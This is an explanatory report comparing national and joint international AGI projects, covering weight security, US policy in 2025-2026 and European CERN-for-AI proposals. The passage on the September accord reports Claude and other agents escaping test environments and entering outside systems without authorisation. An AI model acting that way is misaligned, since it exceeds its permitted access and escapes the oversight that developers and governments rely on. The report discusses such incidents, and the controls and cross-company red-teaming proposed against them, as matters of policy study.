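# National AGI projects and joint international AI projects: security, staff vetting and the steps that fit both

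## What are the two models, and why do near-term steps matter?

National and joint AGI projects are two proposed ways to organise the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful work that people do. In a national project, one government (the United States in most proposals) directs the work, either by owning the laboratories or by controlling them through contracts and law. In a joint project, several governments sponsor and oversee the work together. Today private companies develop the most capable models. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the decision to release one rests with single individuals at the head of firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

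### AGI, superintelligence and model weights

Some definitions of AGI are more demanding than others. The definition above follows a working note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note also requires the AI to do the work more cheaply than human experts, and acknowledges that this is a much higher bar than some people have in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the AI do *most* economically valuable work at or above human level. A system could meet that definition well before it met Forethought's, so a law or treaty that takes effect "at AGI" has to specify what counts as AGI. The draft treaty in the Forethought note leaves that judgment to a committee of experts if necessary.

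Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Many plans treat AGI as a stage on the way to it, since an AI that can do all useful work can also do AI research.

Either kind of project would have to guard its model weights above all. These are the numbers that set how strongly each unit in a neural network acts on the next, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

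A thief who copies the finished weights skips all of that. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explained in a report on securing weights that they are the product of the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into them. To use them, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and enough chips to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model of that period below half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, which would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output at that price. A stolen copy also runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can recall it. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked.

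Weights are the most concentrated target, but algorithmic insights and model outputs are also worth taking. A separate RAND report places algorithmic insights, the know-how that lets a developer reach the same performance with less computing power, among the most strategically valuable assets in AI. In September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) said that China-based companies were training their own models on the outputs of American ones, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. This technique, called distillation, doesn't require stealing the weights, so securing them doesn't prevent it.

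### The Manhattan Project and CERN as images

The Manhattan Project was the US programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) describes it as classified, military-led and devoted to a single use. The paper puts its cost at about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, which would be about $100 billion today.

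American officials now freely compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). A few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". The best-known argument from the analogy is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner writes that other scientists at first ignored Leo Szilard's appeals for secrecy about nuclear research, and that the government stepped in once most of them believed a bomb was possible. He expects a similar sequence with AGI.

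CERN is a particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together. Its scientists publish their results. It runs the Large Hadron Collider. *CERN's next giant leap is a machine that could unlock the universe* (Feresin, 2026) reports that CERN wants to follow the collider with a far bigger machine.

Baldi, who wants a multi-billion-dollar public effort in AI, cites the collider as evidence that societies will fund science on that scale when the political will exists. Others use the name differently. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, presents such a body as a way to give the European Union a say in AI. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) uses the name for an institutional response by scientists to AI's arrival in their own work, which is far from a project to build AGI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former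 OpenAI policy researcher, observes that "CERN for AI" and "Manhattan Project for AI" can each mean various things. The labels leave open, for instance, whether the project replaces existing AI companies or works alongside them, and how anyone commercialises what it invents. Brundage has doubts about continuing to use the CERN label.

### Control and secrecy are separate choices

Who controls a project and how secret it is are separate questions, but both images combine them. One state was in charge of the Manhattan Project, which was extremely secret, while many states run CERN with very little secrecy. Other combinations are possible and have been proposed, so a national project need not be secret, nor a joint one open.

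Chessen and Martell want a national project modelled on the Apollo moon programme, which was public and civilian-led. It would pay for energy supply, data, education and several lines of research, and would aim to spread AI through the whole economy while protecting the most expensive models from theft. For a joint project, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sketches a CERN for AI that could include states otherwise hostile to each other and would need, at a minimum, extremely strong information security. The Forethought proposal is stricter about access to the weights. If the technology allows, each founding state would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of those states agreed.

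| Who controls the project | Mostly open | Mostly secret |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download | A developer that sells access and keeps its weights and methods to itself |
| One state | The Apollo-style programme of Chessen and Martell | A Manhattan Project for AGI |
| Several states | A laboratory on the CERN pattern | The project in the Forethought note, with its divided weights |

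The table simplifies both choices. A project can apply secrecy in layers, publishing its safety research while guarding its training methods and locking up its weights. Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI 2040* how they would like the next years to go. In their scenario, all AI research is made public so that dozens of companies around the world can catch up with the leaders. RAND's analysis suggests that weights are the easiest layer to protect, because they run to terabytes and hardly anyone needs to read them in full. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many staff need to know it.

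A project that starts out closed can open later, but it cannot withdraw model weights once they are published. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* would let such a project publish a model's weights once the risks look low enough, perhaps after better models have surpassed it.

Who controls a project is a separate question from who employs its engineers. Forethought's joint project would contract development out to one or more companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the same people might do the same work under any of the arrangements. It is also hard to distinguish a national project with partners from a joint project with one dominant member. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question whether a US national project should stay purely domestic or include other countries. Forethought's proposal would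 give the United States 52 percent of the votes in a joint project, enough to carry most decisions but not the most important ones. A fair working test is whether the other governments can block something the leading state wants to do. If they cannot, the project is national in substance.

### Regulated private development as the baseline

A third option, regulated private development, is readily available. Companies would keep building frontier models, and governments would set rules for them. Anyone who argues for a national or joint project has to show that it would be better than this option, not just better than the other kind of government-run project.

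In Forethought's assessment, a joint project would have two main advantages over regulated companies. It would be more likely to gain a monopoly on AGI, which could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with risks, and it would involve government more, which could improve security. The drawbacks are concentration of power and a loss of innovation. The author tentatively favours the joint project but is not confident. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, warns about the national model in particular: a single project under direct US government control could damage national security more than the status quo if it is not cautious and secure enough.

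Security is often the first argument for government control, and the same study cites RAND's finding that, without government assistance, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. But a government can assist a company without taking it over, for example by sharing intelligence or helping to guard a building. Another supposed advantage is speed. Berg and Ho estimate that a national project could bring forward the growth in computing power for AI by two years. That would appeal to people worried about falling behind China but alarm people who think AGI is already coming too fast.

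### Planning back from two end states

Backcasting starts from a future that people want and works back to the steps that would produce it, whereas forecasting starts from present trends and projects them forward. John B. Robinson of the University of Waterloo set out the fundamentals of backcasting in 1990, and it is already used for AI. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop in which participants imagined the world they would like to live in ten years from now, then worked back to the forms of openness and governance that could make it possible. The *AI 2040* scenario also begins from a preferred outcome, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040.

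Those exercises each work towards a future that the planners favour, whereas a planner preparing for national and joint projects faces two rival end states and cannot know which will win. The choice may also come late and in a hurry. Forethought's author justifies drafting a detailed treaty that looks politically remote on the grounds that some event could shift opinion suddenly, and leaders would then reach for whatever plan existed. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years. Data centres and trained staff take years to build up. The steps of the next year or two therefore matter because whoever launches a project would start with the buildings, people, contracts and laws already in place.

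One way to handle this is to backcast twice, once from each end state, and compare the lists. Steps that appear on both can begin before anyone has settled the larger argument. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for uncertainty about *when* AGI will arrive. They separate investments that hold up across scenarios, such as government technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination, from strategies that make sense only on a particular timeline. Here the uncertainty is about who will build it, and four questions do the sorting:

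1. Does the step help if the end state is national?
2. Does it help if the end state is joint?
3. What would undoing it cost?
4. How will rivals and allies react to it?

The third question is whether a step locks in a path, meaning that reversing it later would be impossible or very hard. The fourth covers other governments' reactions, which a government may be unable to undo even if it repeals the law that prompted them. Chessen and Martell fear that a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project could start a militarised race with China, and think a peaceful scientific one would carry less risk of conflict. Reactions can also be helpful. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes states taking turns to increase their investments in a shared project, each watching the others; the more a state has committed, the less likely it is to be hiding a rival project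 of similar size.

A government that wants to stop foreign spies from obtaining weights might consider, for example, two measures. One is to keep the machines that hold the weights in a locked, guarded server room and log everyone who enters. The other is a law that bars foreign nationals from working on frontier models.

The server room helps a national project keep its weights from rivals. It does the same for a joint project, where the partners would have an extra reason to want it because each would worry about theft through the others. The room is also useful if companies stay in charge. Undoing it means writing off some construction costs. Rivals lose a chance to steal the weights but could hardly complain about that in public, and allies have little reason to object.

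The law, by contrast, might help a national project by closing off one route for foreign intelligence services, though the project would lose skilled people. In a joint project, it would shut out the partners' citizens, so the government would have to repeal it or add exemptions before work could start. Repeal would take legislative time, and researchers who had left for other jobs might not come back. Allies could also respond with bans of their own. Forethought imagines other countries threatening, among other things, to bar their citizens from working for US-based AI projects in order to push the United States towards a joint project. Rivals could recruit the people the law had turned away.

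The details of a measure can change its score. For example, if a server room admitted only people with a US security clearance, it would keep out most foreign partners much as the law does, although changing an access rule is far quicker than repealing a statute.

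## What would a government-led national project look like, and how close is the United States to one?

Planning backward from a national project requires a fairly exact picture of one. Several Americans have sketched such a project since 2024, and their sketches can now be compared with the US government's AI measures of 2025 and 2026.

### Three American proposals

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *The Project*, both a forecast and a proposal, in June 2024. He expected officials to lose patience with private development as models improved, and expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site while government and industry built an enormous computing cluster. He didn't think the state would have to buy the companies, because cloud providers, AI laboratories and the government could form a joint venture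 through defence contracts. He expected the laboratories to agree more or less voluntarily, much as they had agreed to safety commitments with the White House in 2023.

Much of his case is about security, since he doubted that a start-up could keep its weights from Chinese intelligence. He also thought that if superintelligence proved decisive in war, it should be under a chain of command that answers to an elected president, Congress and the courts, rather than under the head of a San Francisco company. And he wanted the United States to be far enough ahead of China to have time for safety work at the most dangerous stage. Close allies would take part, on the model of the Quebec Agreement, the 1943 British-American pact on the atomic bomb. The project would still be national unless those allies could block an American decision.

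In a short recommendation to Congress in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a similar programme, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as AI that matches or beats people in every cognitive domain. That definition goes well beyond economically useful work and comes close to superintelligence. Under the proposal, leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies would receive multiyear contracts, and the secretary of defence would give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating. This is the top grade in a system that obliges suppliers to fill government orders first.

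The commission wanted to keep a lead over China. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, complained that it had made this enormous proposal almost without argument. He had a point, because the commission offered a comparison with the Manhattan Project in place of reasons. It also didn't say who would direct the programme, what would happen to the companies' other business or who could stop it.

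*America's Superintelligence Project*, which the consultancy Gladstone AI published in April 2025, is far more detailed. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote it, concentrated on what could go wrong. They described an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. They also pointed out that American data centres depend on components from China, so China could delay deliveries or tamper with the parts. They argued that a serious project would have to plan its buildings, suppliers and staff around attack by another state from the start, and would also need ways to keep control of the AI and supervise the people in charge.

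These proposals overlap, but their main concerns call for different degrees of government involvement. Preventing theft doesn't by itself require a government takeover. To carry out the largest possible training run, the government would have to combine computing power that now belongs to competing companies. To put the technology under public authority, it would need a legal right to give orders, which supplying guards and money doesn't provide.

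### Forms of government control

Buying from AI companies is the mildest way for a government to gain influence over them. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A buyer can set conditions on security, testing and use, and can pay for work that a company wouldn't otherwise do. But the company can turn the contract down, and $200 million is small compared with what these companies raise from investors.

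A government can also buy shares. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. Depending on its terms, a similar stake in an AI laboratory could give the government votes or a veto over particular decisions, such as moving the model weights abroad.

The Defense Production Act is a more forceful instrument. Congress passed it in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and it gives the president several separate powers:

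- Title I lets the government require companies to accept its orders and fill them first. The DX rating belongs to this system.
- Title III lets it use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production.
- Title VII lets it demand information from industry, among other things.

The Biden administration used the power to demand information in its 2023 AI order, which required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. Technology groups threatened to challenge the order, according to the news site NOTUS, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

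Title I works well for chips, transformers and gas turbines, because factories already make them and the government only wants its orders filled first. It is much less clear whether a president could use the Act to make a company train a particular model, or drop its own limits on how customers use one. The Act also provides no obvious way to take over a laboratory. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A president who wanted to take over the frontier developers against their will would probably need a new law, and certainly a large appropriation.

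| Form of control | What the government decides | What the companies keep |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The conditions on what it buys | Their research plans, weights and other customers |
| Part ownership | Whatever its shares allow, possibly including vetoes | Daily management and most decisions |
| Defense Production Act | Whose orders come first, and what industry has to disclose | Ownership, and probably the choice of what to develop |
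| Joint venture | The goals, security rules and main uses, together with the companies | A share in the work and perhaps in the profits |
| Full centralisation | What to train, who may work on it and who may use it | At most a role as contractor |

Full centralisation could follow the pattern of the American nuclear-weapons laboratories, which the government owns and contractors run. It would probably need a ban on rival training runs above a certain size, because researchers who disliked the arrangement could otherwise leave and start again elsewhere.

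### The scale a project could reach

Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how large a project the United States could manage by the end of 2027. They based the budget on the Apollo programme, which at its peak took about 0.8 percent of US economic output a year, a share that would now be about $244 billion. After allowing for improvements in chips, they estimated that this budget could pay for the equivalent of about 27 million Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. A single training run using all of them could perform roughly 2 × 10^29 calculations, about 10,000 times as many as went into GPT-4.

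Electricity was the obvious obstacle, since the project would need an estimated 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Supplying this seemed feasible because developers already planned to add more gas-fired capacity than that, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to direct power and equipment to the project.

This is an estimate of what is possible with extraordinary political backing. Today's companies use many of their chips to serve customers and run thousands of smaller experiments, and a project that did the same would have fewer left for its largest training run. Money may also matter less than the comparison with Apollo suggests. By 2025, the largest American technology companies were together spending more than $244 billion a year on data centres and other equipment. The government could add the power to combine machines that rival firms own and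 to get them connected to the grid quickly.

### A design with brakes

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, by Hastings-Woodhouse, proposes a set of internal institutions to make such a project safer if one happens. The most important is a board with binding authority to overrule the project's leadership, unlike the safety boards at many organisations, which only advise.

A board can only act on what it knows, so the design includes reporting triggers, which are events or test results that oblige staff to notify it. The project needs to set these in advance because a team close to a breakthrough has a strong incentive to dismiss a worrying result as an anomaly. Pause protocols likewise specify in advance which work halts and what must happen before it resumes, so that staff don't have to settle these questions during a crisis. Auditors would check whether staff follow the rules.

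The remaining two institutions concern other countries. A geopolitics division would study how other states see the project and might respond to it. A verification project would develop ways for rivals to check each other's promises about AI. If the national project later wanted to slow down, it might then be able to offer China a way to verify the slowdown as well as a promise. Verification work is an unusual part of a national project, and it would be just as useful to a joint one.

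The board is the weak point of Hastings-Woodhouse's design. In a project within the executive branch, its members would be telling the president's own appointees to stop. Congress could write the board's powers into law, but presidents have long contested limits on their right to dismiss officials. If a president can quickly replace the board, its authority is binding only until the first serious disagreement. The design therefore depends on legislation more than the earlier proposals do, even though it is the most concerned with how the project runs internally.

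### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the federal programme that most resembles a Manhattan Project on paper, but it is not an AGI project. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy runs it and is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, train AI models on that data, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate parts of research in subjects including fusion, materials and biotechnology.

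A later national project could use Genesis's computing sites, its staff's experience of secure research and its working relationships with AI companies. But Genesis uses frontier models largely as industry supplies them. The Department of Energy doesn't direct what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train, and it doesn't hold the weights of their models.

### Executive Order 14409 and the review of new models

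For its first year, the second Trump administration mostly tried to remove rules. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for examining and removing burdensome regulations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The tone changed in spring 2026 after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed the intelligence community, according to NOTUS. In May, an analysis in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, described the emerging approach as "dominating AI by understanding it".

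A draft executive order from May would have invited companies to give the government up to 90 days with a new model, though some in industry wanted 14. Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony, over concerns that the policy could reduce America's technological lead. On 2 June 2026 he signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, without a ceremony (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The order also sets up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information, directs agencies to improve their own defences and expands hiring of people with AI skills, as the trade site PPC Land reported.

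The review of new models starts with a classified benchmark, which the government uses to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer with such a model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Trusted partners get early access next, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure before the model's general release.

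Accounts of the order differ on when the 30 days come. An Associated Press story in Newsday described a review of up to a month before public release. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, places the 30 days before release to the other trusted partners. BGR compared the signed text with the draft clause by clause, so its version is probably more exact. Under that version, a developer who goes through every stage could wait longer than a month before selling to the public.

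The order formally keeps early access voluntary and cannot be read as a licensing or clearance requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026). Companies don't have to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The order still goes further than the administration had wanted a year earlier. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) noted that federal agencies must expand their oversight of advanced systems, though by less than the abandoned draft envisaged. The final text also added the commerce secretary to the officials who must take part in the consultations, which gives a civilian department a formal role in what might otherwise have been left to security agencies.

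The administration has not published the framework that followed in August, so outsiders can't tell what a developer hands over, what officials do when a model worries them, or how hard they press a company that hesitates. It is understandable that the benchmark is secret, since a public test of hacking ability could help attackers and would be easy to train for. Withholding the rules of the procedure is harder to justify, because a voluntary scheme depends on companies knowing what they are free to refuse, and Congress and the public can't judge whether companies know this.

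### The September accord

By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Several AI company leaders had called for slower development. On 29 September, Trump met industry leaders at the White House and signed an agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign.

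The same day, Trump signed an order that makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's term for AI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* explained that the order applies the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence to the new name and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose new wording to Congress. The term therefore does not refer specifically to AI that surpasses people, and an American document from late 2026 that uses it may be about an ordinary chatbot.

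The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits to four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
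2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards. The accord gives the government no part in any of the four layers. Each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's own directors. The commitments concern whether controls operate "as intended", so each company decides what its controls should do. The accord sets no common threshold at which training must stop. It also includes no penalties or timetable, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence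 Force*.

Trump called the document "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read it as making self-regulation the official American response to the summer's failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both said it was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled. In the text, the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress was at an impasse, so Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as a stopgap for legislation, which Trump opposed.

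### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also take part, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

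The Force has little formal power. It had no budget and no authority from Congress when Trump set it up, Stan reported, and its task is to coordinate the government's dealings with everyone from AI companies to religious organisations. But its leaders have considerable powers of their own. Ferguson's FTC had already opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over agents that escaped their test environments. Ferguson can therefore demand documents from the companies the Force contacts.

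By 16 October the Force had begun work with a 120-day deadline, which would fall around the middle of February 2027. It told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning is stronger than the accord's language, but without a statute the Force has to rely on the powers of its members' agencies to enforce it.

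The purpose of the White House's SI Force is still open to debate. In a December 2026 opinion piece that RealClearPolitics listed as *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win*, Frances Townsend saw it as an opportunity to strengthen national security. With an intelligence chief at its head, the force could come to serve that purpose, but it could equally remain a committee that only holds meetings.

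### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The harshest step the government has taken against a frontier developer arose from a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any such restrictions from a supplier. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain the model on the military's terms. He instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company's products out of defence work.

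The designation rested on two laws, and the courts have so far split over them. In August a federal court in California found the designation under one law unconstitutional because the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reviewed the litigation.

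The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every developer that keeps its weights and updates its models has that ability. If the argument holds, the Pentagon could in principle raise it against any supplier that won't hand over control, without nationalising it.

Even so, the dispute was about how the government may use a finished model. The Pentagon did not try to choose what Anthropic trained next, move its researchers or take custody of its weights. It also pushed Anthropic out, whereas a government setting up a national project would do everything it could to bring a leading developer in.

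### Voluntary cooperation or licensing in practice

As of December 2026, American policy includes some parts of the national projects proposed in 2024 and 2025, but very little of their command structure.

| Feature | Position in the United States |
|---|---|
| A single body directs AGI development | No; the companies choose what to train |
| Pooled computing power | For science, under the Genesis Mission |
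| A board with binding authority | No; the Force coordinates, and the accord relies on each company's own directors |
| Reporting triggers | The Force has told laboratories to report incidents, without a statute of its own |
| Pause protocols | No; developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before wider release |
| Audit | External assessment of company controls, under a voluntary accord |
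| A geopolitics division and a verification project | Neither the June order nor the accord creates one |

On one reading, the existing measures amount to voluntary cooperation. Order 14409 explicitly excludes licensing, and the accord has no penalties. On the day of the signing, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Industry complaints also sank the May draft, and the review period in its replacement was a third as long. By this standard, Biden's 2023 order was more coercive, since its reporting duties were mandatory.

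On the second reading, the United States now has a licensing system in practice, though it has passed no law to create one. Officials use a secret test to decide which models need attention, and they ask to see those models before anyone else does. The officials who coordinate AI policy include the head of the intelligence agencies and the chairman of a regulator that is investigating two of the developers. After the Anthropic affair, every company knows that it can lose its place in the defence market if it disagrees with the government. A developer might well treat a request for 30 days' access as an order. Aschenbrenner expected laboratories to join a national project this way, by agreeing to something they felt unable to refuse.

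The first reading is right about the law, and the public evidence for the second is mostly circumstantial. Microsoft and Amazon could decline the accord in front of the president. Anthropic's penalty followed from a dispute over military use, and nobody has shown that officials threatened a developer for skipping a pre-release review. But much of the evidence that would settle the question is not public, including the August framework and the conversations around each release. The clearest test would be whether a developer could refuse early access, release a covered model anyway and keep its federal contracts.

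Even a strict licensing system would fall well short of a national project. A licensing authority can hold back a finished model, but the head of a national project decides what to build, whose chips to use and for what purpose. To create a national project, Congress would have to provide money and legal authority, and someone would have to take charge of several competing companies. The period in which Aschenbrenner predicts this will happen begins in January 2027. The federal government has spent the past year learning what the companies are building but has not yet tried to build it itself.

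## What would a joint international project look like?

No group of governments is building AGI either, though many people have called for a "CERN for AI". Ursula von der Leyen promised one in July 2024 while she was seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long dreamed of one. They had very different institutions in mind, and the phrase now covers at least four:

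| Meaning | What the members share | What happens to other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| A research facility | Computing time and grants for scientists | They carry on as before |
| A European competitor | Money, staff and the resulting models | They carry on, with a new rival |
| A safety laboratory | Safety research, testing and security engineering | They carry on, and may take part |
| A sole developer | The whole effort to build AGI | They stop, or work only with permission |

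A facility, a competitor and a safety laboratory could all exist at once, alongside today's companies. A sole developer would be the hardest version to set up, because governments would have to stop or license everyone else's frontier work, but it is also the only version that would settle who controls AGI.

### A research facility for scientists

The Commission is keeping von der Leyen's promise with the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), according to Science Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception*. RAISE links existing computers and institutes across Europe and, unlike CERN, has no central site. Maria Cristina Russo, a research director at the Commission, said it would give a biologist in Copenhagen or a humanities scholar in Rome access to large-scale AI.

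The European Commission launched RAISE in November 2025, with a €107 million series of grants at its core. At the end of August 2026 it was still in a pilot phase and recruiting scientists for its advisory board, according to era.gv.at's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). The grants are too small to pay for a leading model, and the Commission doesn't intend RAISE to build one. At most, a joint AGI project could gain some experience of sharing computing power across borders from it.

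### A European competitor to American companies

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a much bigger institution to build trustworthy European AI. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out how it might run. In its later comments on the plans for RAISE, the Centre argued that European scientists' slow adoption of AI reflected a deeper problem, Europe's lack of enough trustworthy AI of its own.

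The proposed project is meant to help European industry from the start, and to be able eventually to work on the most advanced AI systems in the world. It would study the basic science of reliable AI, scale up promising methods, develop applications and work on hardware. At least a quarter of its spending on computing and staff would go to this basic science, because managers might otherwise start to favour quick results.

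The research structure borrows from ARPA, the American defence agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would have wide freedom to back risky projects at universities and companies, and the institution could be a success even if only a tenth of its programmes met their goals. In-house teams would do the work that needs close collaboration or tight security.

Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of their representatives, advised by two independent expert boards. One would check that the work still served the institution's mission, and the other would deal with scaling and deployment. The founders would be the states of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years.

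This joint project would not include the United States or nearly any of today's leading developers. It could affect how the world gets AGI only by catching up with them or by giving Europe something to bargain with.

European governments have started to build parts of such a competitor, on a far smaller scale. In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to develop an open-source frontier model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). On 2 December the French presidency announced a public-private laboratory for "sovereign" AI research (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Seven countries back the non-profit laboratory, which will combine public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept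 pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the full name as the European Future AI Lab, puts initial funding above €1 billion and expects operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027. The higher figure may include the public contribution. Even if the lab spent its first €1 billion within three years, that would be about a thirtieth of the money in the Centre's plan.

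Computing power is also short. Petropoulos and colleagues noted that the EU capped its investment in computers for any one "AI factory" at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of the best Nvidia chips of the time, while OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than 100,000. The EU then planned much larger "gigafactories", but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that this plan was stalling when the summit took place in November 2026.

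On the gap in spending, the blueprint cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively few resources that had just shown that the richest developer doesn't always win. But DeepSeek was a single company with a single research team, whereas Europe now has a grant scheme, a consortium and a new laboratory, each with its own leadership. The blueprint itself listed a lack of concentrated talent among the reasons earlier European efforts fell short.

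### Brundage's shared safety laboratory

The plan that Brundage sketches starts as a safety laboratory and ends as the world's leading AI developer. A small coalition of companies and countries would begin it and gradually admit others. He calls it the "5-4-5 Plan", after the top levels of three scales: level 5 for the security of model weights, level 4 for safety and level 5 for capability. The coalition would reach them in that order, though he expects the steps to overlap:

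1. **Security.** Members design secure chips and data centres together. Brundage thinks that today's AI data centres are either big and insecure or secure and small. Companies could share a site's power supply and guards while keeping their chips separate.
2. **Safety.** Each company lets its rivals' experts try to make its models misbehave. Outside scientists study the inner workings of the best models on site or through special interfaces, so nobody has to publish the weights. The members also merge their separate safety policies into one.
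3. **Capability.** Members combine chips, engineers and trade secrets to take one system, or a few, well beyond human ability.
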